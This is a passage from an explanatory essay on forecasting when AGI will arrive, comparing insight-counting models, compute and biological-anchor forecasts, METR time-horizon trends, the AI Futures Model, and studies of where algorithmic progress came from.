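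The gamma distribution also changes what a forecaster should infer from years without AGI. Suppose AGI needs two insights and has not arrived after ten years. If everyone can see that neither insight has been found, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is still 26%. But people often fail to recognise a breakthrough when it happens. If nobody can tell whether one of the two has already been found, the chance rises to 45%, because there may well be only one left. The estimate rises here, rather than falling with each year of failure as in the previous section, because the rate is fixed and progress can happen unnoticed.

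### Changing the assumptions

The calculation wrongly assumes that insights are identical, countable and independent. The next table gives the ten-year chance of AGI with one assumption changed at a time. The weights stay at 30, 30, 20 and 20%, and AGI is still certain if no insight is missing.

| Assumption | One needed | Two needed | Three needed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insight per decade, as above | 63% | 26% | 8% | 56% |
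| Rate unknown: one per 5 years or one per 20, at even odds | 63% | 34% | 17% | 59% |
| Only half of breakthroughs are ones that AGI needs | 39% | 9% | 1% | 44% |
| Insights differ in size | 39% | 29% | 8% | 49% |
| Each insight split into two, arriving twice as often | 59% | 14% | 2% | 51% |
| Parallel work, one per decade on each problem | 63% | 40% | 25% | 62% |
| Parallel work, one per decade shared between the problems | 63% | 15% | 2% | 53% |
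| Each insight has a 50% chance of making another unnecessary | 63% | 45% | 22% | 62% |
| Two years of development after the last insight | 55% | 19% | 5% | 51% |

Uncertainty about the rate matters most when several insights are missing. If the rate turns out to be high, all of them come quickly, and most of the probability of an early date comes from this possibility. Multiplying separate chances together, as in the 0.8% calculation, ignores the fact that all the insights depend on the same rate.

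The row on size assumes that two-thirds of insights are worth half a unit of progress and one-third are worth two, so the average is still one. A typical insight is then too small to fill a one-unit gap, and the chance of filling that gap drops from 63% to 39%. But a single large insight can fill a two-unit gap, so the chance of filling that one rises slightly. Greenblatt similarly suggests that as the field grows, many separate advances should average out into a smoother trend, though this works less well if a few ideas matter vastly more than the rest.

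Lists of insights drawn up in hindsight depend on who writes them. One historian might count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a single insight, while another counts several or none. Such lists may also leave out recent ideas because nobody yet knows which of them mattered. Suppose a historian splits every insight in two, so that AGI needs twice as many and they arrive twice as often. Only the counting has changed, and the average wait is the same. Yet the chance of getting what used to be two insights by a given date falls from 26% to 14%, because short and long waits balance out more when there are more steps.

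Taking the rate from one list and the count from another is a worse mistake. Demski's two changes in four years suggest one insight every two years. Combining that rate with a count of zero to three much larger ideas would give a 96% probability that all the needed ideas arrive within the next ten years.

The main calculation also describes strict sequence, in which researchers can't start looking for the next insight until they have the previous one. Parallel work is faster if each problem has its own researchers, who solve such problems once a decade on average. With three missing insights, the chance then triples to 25%. But if the whole field averages one breakthrough per decade and splits its effort across three problems, each gets only a third of that rate, and a breakthrough on one doesn't speed up work on the other two. The chance then falls to 2%, lower than in strict sequence, where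 the whole field moves on to the next problem after each breakthrough.

One insight may also make another unnecessary. Crazy Stone's random games, for example, removed the need for a rule for judging Go positions. Similarly, an agent that learns continually from its own actions might build a world model along the way, so the two items on the list would be one. The table is based on even odds that each insight found while others are still missing makes another unnecessary, which raises the chance for two insights from 26% to 45%. AI that can do AI research would be the extreme case, since it might find all the remaining insights.

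Greenblatt expects the gains from large breakthroughs to arrive gradually as researchers work out how best to use them. A two-year delay for this work lowers the total to 51%.

All these changes together move the total less than changing the weights does. The totals in the table run from 44% to 62%. Someone who expects each solved problem to keep revealing another for a long time might put 10, 20, 30 and 40% on zero, one, two and three insights, which gives a total of 34%. Someone impressed by how many supposed limits AI has passed might choose 60, 20, 10 and 10%, which gives 76%. Most of the difference comes from the weight on zero, which depends on how far existing methods will go with more compute.

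## Forecasting from compute and capability trends

Forecasters who give some probability to AGI needing no new insights still have to say when existing methods will reach it. They usually estimate how much compute AGI needs, project how fast developers' compute will grow, and find the year in which developers will have enough. Forecasters have used this approach since the 1980s, and until recently most of them based their estimates of the required compute on the human brain.

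### From Moravec to biological anchors

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. In 1988 he put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations a second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. By 2002 a Japanese supercomputer, the Earth Simulator, had passed that speed, running at about 36 trillion calculations a second, but no AGI followed. Moravec had already moved his date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made forecasts of the same kind, both for the late 2020s.

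Moravec's figure was the compute needed to run a mind that already exists. Developers also have to train one, so in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute for training. Cotra used several "biological anchors":

- *A human lifetime.* If a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, it performs 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years.
- *Evolution.* This anchor counts all the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain. Its upper end was 10^52.
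- *The size of the brain.* This is the cost of training a neural network about as large as the brain. It depends heavily on how long the network must work before it gets useful feedback, which could be seconds or years.
- *The size of the genome.* This is a similar calculation for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome could specify.

Cotra weighted these estimates to get a probability distribution over the compute required, then projected when a developer could afford each amount. The milestone was "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's median forecast was 2052, with a 78% chance of arrival by 2100.

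Training Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 calculations. That exceeded the lowest anchor, the lifetime estimate, yet PaLM was nowhere near AGI. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to an earlier date, 2040, partly because scaling up deep learning now seemed more likely to be enough, and partly because Cotra had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative.

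Two later models base their compute requirements on the same anchors. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI research, and the main input is how much more compute is needed to automate all of these tasks than to automate 20% of them. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) also models automation and its effects on the economy.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date or median | Later history |
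|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Missed; he changed it to 2040 in 1999 |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |
| Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | 2052 | About 2030 with updated trends |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2023 | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s with updated trends |
| GATE | 2025 | 2034 | Not yet due |

The figure of about 2030 for biological anchors comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Moravec's error and Cotra's probable error have different causes. Moravec was roughly right, even a little cautious, about the growth of computers, but his estimate of the computing power required was too low or left something out. Cotra's date now looks late because compute and algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Nobody can confirm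 her estimate of the compute required until someone builds the AI in question.

The AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good because Kurzweil and Legg's AGI forecasts were probably much closer than those of most people at the time. That judgment assumes that AGI will arrive around the time they predicted.

### Where new ideas enter the forecast

Cotra's projection has three parts: cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. New ideas enter only through the third. Forecasters multiply all three together to get effective compute:

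Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need than before to reach the same performance. If a new training method gets the same test score with a third of the calculations, efficiency has tripled, and a developer with the same hardware has three times as much effective compute.

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If both factors grow at a steady pace, then:

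Years to wait = log(1,000) / log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 3 times | 12.3 times | 2.8 years |
| 4.1 times | 1.3 times | 5.3 times | 4.1 years |
| 4.1 times | None | 4.1 times | 4.9 years |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 6.3 years |

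These growth rates are illustrative. The second row is close to Cotra's 2020 assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which makes the wait three years. If physical compute triples each year, as Wiblin says available compute does, algorithms supply the remaining factor of about 3.3.

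New ideas come in lumps, but the formula treats them as a smooth flow. If an idea that made training ten times as efficient arrived every 2.1 years, the average gain would be threefold per year. The lumps hardly matter over a decade, but in a forecast of two or three years, one more or one fewer such idea changes the date by about 11 months at the rates in the first row.

A more serious difficulty is that effective compute can represent every new idea except insights in the strict sense, the kind that the insight-dependent view is about. The efficiency gain from an idea is the compute that the old method needs to reach a milestone divided by the compute that the new one needs. If the old method would never reach the milestone, however large the machine, the gain is infinite and cannot be averaged into a trend.

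The size of the gain also depends on the test. A method may make a model far more efficient at mathematics but do little for its writing, so effective compute has no definite value until someone chooses a measure of performance. The AI Futures Project now often uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its forecasters have also come to doubt that a single number for training compute determines what a model can do.

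The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation borrowed from economics. The yearly gain in efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(1 − β) times a factor that grows with the compute developers use for experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If β is 1 and experimental compute stops growing, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. If it rose from 1 to 3 in the first year, it would then go to 5 and 7, and would take about 500 years to reach 1,000. The real value of β is uncertain, but the example shows how much the 6.3-year figure depends on ideas continuing to arrive at the same pace without more compute.

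### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AGI since the early 2000s, published an essay that called biology-inspired forecasts "the trick that never works". He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they also use calculations differently, so the number of calculations in a brain, a lifetime or all of evolution is weak evidence of how many an AGI will need.

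A better method needs less compute, so the compute required for AGI depends on what researchers know when they build it. Yudkowsky thought AGI would use a method nobody had in 2020, in which case nobody then could say how much compute it would need. Byrnes, for example, expects AGI to need a thousandth of the training compute that went into LLMs in 2022, so estimates based on biological anchors could be far off.

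Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are more useful for setting a rough latest date for AGI than for finding the most likely year. On his reading, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to reach AGI largely by brute force, with methods similar to those already known, so the possibility of a cleverer method is a reason to expect AGI before that date. Cotra's model also includes a steady fall in the compute required as algorithms improve, so it doesn't assume that methods stay as they were in 2020.

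Karnofsky's reply works only if brute force can produce AGI. If deep learning would stall short of AGI at any scale, the anchors set no upper limit on the wait, because developers could pass every one of them and still lack the necessary idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly criticizes forecasters for assuming, rather than demonstrating, the link between brain-equivalent compute and AGI.

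Since 2021, AI has improved enormously through deep learning at larger scale, with additions such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This happened without the wholesale change of method that Yudkowsky expected, which supports Karnofsky's side more than his on that point. But 2052 now looks like a poor median, and anyone who planned around it would have been badly misled. They would have done better to follow Karnofsky's advice and treat such dates as late limits.

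### Extrapolating what AI can do

A forecaster can measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend, without reference to the brain. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes.

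METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the 50% horizon, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

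The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. It also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

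The trend has accelerated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November 2026 and used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

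Forecasters who followed the trend have tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that the forecast already looked much too conservative, though METR's 95% range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

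A trend in measured ability includes the effect of every idea that helped to produce it, even ideas that companies kept secret, so the forecaster doesn't need a separate estimate of algorithmic efficiency. But the forecaster now has to determine whether the measure means the same thing at every task length, and what length corresponds to the milestone.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute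 range. It doesn't explain the speed since then. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months entirely above that range.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for a forecast, because at one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by only about five months.

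A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. Its original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay a milestone by less than two years, since it is just over five doublings. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which is more damaging. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted.

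*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's newest tasks, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI depends on this kind of judgment, a trend in checkable software tasks could keep rising without showing when AGI will arrive.

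### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which combines METR's time-horizon trend with effective compute. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how the time horizon rises with effective compute, then calculates how much effective compute would give the horizon an Automated Coder needs, without any comparison to the brain.

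The required horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. As with a compute threshold, exponential growth reduces the effect of this uncertainty on the forecast date. Starting from one working week and doubling every four months, an AI's horizon would reach one working month in 8 months, one year in 23 months, and 100 years in 49 months. A 1,200-fold difference in the required horizon therefore changes the date by less than three and a half years.

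The shape of the curve matters at least as much. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and an ordinary exponential never gets there. The AI Futures Project therefore favours a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling is easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before:

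Total time for all doublings = 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months the horizon is infinite. With an ordinary exponential, Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2034 instead of 2029. One critic calculated that changing the setting for how much easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Past data can't settle the choice between the two curves because they look nearly the same until close to the end.

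The forecasts have moved quickly, as these medians for an Automated Coder show:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The forecasts moved earlier again in November, when Lifland and colleagues accounted for new evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research.

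Changes to the model itself have had effects just as large. The group's previous model, from April 2025, gave dates between January 2027 and September 2028 for a similar milestone with Lifland's median inputs. The December model gave December 2031. The main correction was to how the model handled AI's help with research. Among other errors, the earlier model had wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find.

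The August revision added two other ways to estimate the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use the coding speed-up, or "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In their simple version, the excess of the speed-up over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder:

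Doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25

Wait = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. That date depends on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who might overestimate the benefit, reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a current speed-up of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and a speed-up of 4 gives autumn 2027.

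The third method uses revenue. The model fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, and used a rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute the company devotes to customers.

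Kokotajlo chose the inputs before seeing the results, and was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because he chose all the inputs and all three methods use the same model of how effective compute grows. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

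*AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in April 2025, is a better test of their judgment because it described AI progress month by month. By August 2026, actual progress had run at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used. The forecast did not fail badly in those sixteen months, which is a short record but long enough for a forecast of very rapid progress to have done so.

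### Allowing the trend to break

Forecasters who extrapolate a smooth trend assume that future ideas will matter about as much as past ones. Kokotajlo questioned this assumption when he presented the December model, and asked whether forecasters should instead assign a yearly probability to a new paradigm changing the slope. The model did not include such a probability.

To use his suggestion, a forecaster needs a yearly chance of a break. A commenter on Greenblatt's forecast for early 2027 took one from Laplace's rule. METR's horizon had followed an exponential for six years, which counts as six trials without a break, so:

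P(break within two years) = 2 / (6 + 2 + 1) = 22%

If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is 11%. The commenter treated 11% as an upper limit for Greenblatt's estimate of 6%, since only some upward breaks would be large enough to produce AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners so soon.

It is doubtful that the trend had gone six years without a break. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, puts growth at about three times a year before 2024 and about ten times a year since. It attributes the change to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Kokotajlo has given the same explanation. If the change in 2024 was a break, the record is one break in six years, and Laplace's method gives a 42% chance of another within two years:

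P(no break in two years) = 6/8 × 7/9 = 58%

The rule also assumes even odds of a break in the first year, which is as arbitrary here as it was for AGI. But it gives the forecaster a number to work with. Suppose a milestone is 12 doublings away and the horizon doubles three times a year, so a smooth trend reaches it in four years. Suppose also that an upward break and a downward break each have the commenter's 11% chance of happening within two years, and that there are no later breaks. If an upward break doubles the pace, the milestone arrives in two to three years. If a downward break halves it, the milestone arrives in six to eight years. The median is still four years, but the forecast now puts 11% on the earlier dates and 11% on the later ones.

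This is still a compute-driven forecast, because the horizon keeps growing after a break. A forecaster who takes the insight-dependent view seriously would also allow for the possibility that progress stops. Suppose there is a 30% chance that existing methods stall halfway, after six doublings, and that the idea needed to restart progress then arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year. If they stall, the median wait rises from 4 years to about 11. Across both possibilities, the median stays at 4 years because the chance of a stall is below 50%, but the time until the forecaster is 90% sure of arrival rises from 4 years to 15.

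## Testing whether insights arrive independently of compute

The 30% chance of a stall in that example is only an illustration. To choose a better figure, forecasters can study how AI has improved so far and ask how much of the improvement depended on rare new ideas. The two views lead to different expectations:

| | Compute-driven view | Insight-dependent view |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from new ideas | Many small ones | A few large ones |
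| Where an idea pays off | Mainly where developers have plenty of compute | At any scale, once somebody has the idea |
| Who could have found it | Many people, so the date could hardly have changed | Few people, so the date could have been very different |

Neither view strictly requires everything in its column. An idea could be rare and still be worth little without a large machine.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

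In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that developers of language models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. This reduction is the algorithmic part of effective compute. The estimate came from a statistical comparison of hundreds of models, so it doesn't show which ideas produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the figure from the contributions of individual ideas.

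They started with ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and swapped its modern components for older ones. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.

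These gains overlap. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues explain that an old part might work worse in a modern model than in its original one, just as a Model T engine might in a modern car, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Published estimates for other improvements (mixture-of-experts, better training data and better ways of cutting text into pieces) raise the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

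Most of it may come from ideas whose value grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

Loss − 1.9 = constant / compute^a

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how the saving changes with scale:

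Transformer's saving in compute is proportional to (LSTM's compute)^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = (LSTM's compute)^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and at 2017 compute levels it was about 77-fold. The other changes to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so their combined gain was about the same at low compute as at high compute.

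The other idea that grew in value was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would build a model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 10 each. The old rule wastes more compute as the total grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed each rule in turn.

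At the compute levels of 2023, the pieces multiply to:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rebalancing) × 2.6 (the other ideas) ≈ 3,360

Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. The two ideas that depend on scale account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88%, and the Transformer alone for 72%. The reconstructed total of 3,360 is smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small untested ideas could explain the gap, but Ho's estimate may also be too high. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for a bias in such estimates could lower them by about a factor of ten, which would put Ho's below the reconstructed total.

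The 3,360 figure is much less certain than it looks because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to the leading models of 2023, which used over 10,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 calculations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two ideas still made up most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

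### Why both camps can claim the result

The main finding for the insight-dependent view is that two ideas outweighed all the others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refinements. A forecaster who averages algorithmic gains into a yearly rate is largely spreading one event, the Transformer, over eleven years.

Someone who holds the compute-driven view can reply that those ideas got most of their value from compute. With only 10^16 calculations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to about a 20-fold gain. The LSTMs also kept improving with compute, at least at the sizes tested, so by the strict definition the Transformer was a gain in efficiency, not an insight. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year, and at that pace a 352-fold gain equals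 about four years of growth. This assumes that developers could have used the extra compute on LSTMs, which are hard to train across many chips because they read text one step at a time.

The result also undermines the assumption behind effective compute that hardware growth and algorithmic gains are separate factors. Suppose developers keep building the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Their algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. A forecaster who uses the LSTM as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody had a new idea.

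This changes the forecast for a world where compute stops growing. The previous section's example assumed that efficiency would keep tripling every year, so a 1,000-fold gain would take 6.3 years. In the reconstruction, the ideas that work equally well at any scale gave a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 80 years, or about 30 if the rough published estimates for data and text-cutting are included. Another idea as good as the Transformer could shorten this much further, but researchers might have trouble recognising one, because ideas that depend on scale can look unimpressive in small tests and some might even make small models worse. This weakens the claim that people could keep looking for the missing idea equally well on existing machines.

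### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, but Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, did in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They used the recipes to train models on the different collections, with up to 10^19 calculations, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

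At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and changing the recipe had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections drew on far more of the web, and their makers filtered the text with methods such as a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

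Upgrading data and recipes together yielded much less than the 44-fold gain found by multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years. The gains overlap, as they did for the components in the ablations, so the exact split between data and recipes is less meaningful than it seems.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest single step in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Both studies found fairly small gains from later changes to model design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that both explanations may be right, with software progress coming mostly from better data and a few changes that depend on scale.

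Better filtering fits the compute-driven view well. Researchers can try many filters, train a model on each result and keep what works, so the gains arrive often enough for forecasters to average them. But most of these collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering can't keep improving a fixed stock of text forever. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data (text that AI produces) can extend that stock. They expect careful filtering to matter less for the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

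The small experiments could miss the main value of new model designs. Patel and Han point out that much of this work made large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small-scale test would measure almost none of that benefit. If a training run would fail without an idea, the idea counts as an insight in the strict sense at that scale.

Reinforcement learning on language models shows how hard it is to separate an idea from the conditions it depends on. The method works only if some of the model's attempts succeed, so it would have done little for a much weaker model. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) calls the method's recent success an algorithmic breakthrough, but also largely a data breakthrough, because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

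### Sudden jumps in other technologies

If large ideas cause large jumps, the history of other technologies should contain such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for them in 38 trends from 21 case studies. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 1% a year and one invention raised it by 20%, the jump would be worth about 18 years. The researchers classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of more than 100 years as large.

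*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps in progress, each equal to at least ten years at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 63 separate events produced all 88. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much, but ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the steamship Great Eastern, which seems to have been worth around 400 years of growth in ship size.

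AI Impacts (2015) mostly investigated cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so these numbers do not give a base rate for jumps in AI. The more informative result is that 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of even ten years despite this selection. The count also depends on the shape assumed for the old trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876 when compared with linear or exponential trends, but none when compared with a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

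The size of the Transformer's jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Its 77-fold advantage in 2017 was worth about three years of compute growth at 4.1-fold a year, too little to count as even a moderate jump. But it was worth about 50 years of progress from ideas that work at any scale, which added 9% a year. Large ideas can look small on a graph of AI progress because compute is growing so fast.

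### Whether somebody else would have found it

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes these examples from the writer Brian Potter, who thinks simultaneous invention is common. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961, using 264 historical cases, that discoveries usually have several possible discoverers and are therefore inevitable once enough is known. If he was right, removing any one inventor would hardly change the date of a discovery.

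The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of simultaneous discoveries show only that several people can have the same idea, because nobody compiled them by surveying all ideas. Customs for giving credit also affect the lists. INSEAD Knowledge describes a method that finds simultaneous discoveries by looking at how scientists share credit between similar papers, but technological inventions have no equivalent custom.

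Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's thesis on a large scale. They measured disruption, as Ashouri and colleagues did for patents, by comparing three groups of later papers:

Disruption index = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both it and its references) / (all of those papers + papers citing only its references)

If 300 later papers cite only the new work, 60 cite both it and its references, and 240 cite only its references, the index is (300 − 60) / 600, or 0.4. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had an index above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, because each had replaced the same earlier work.

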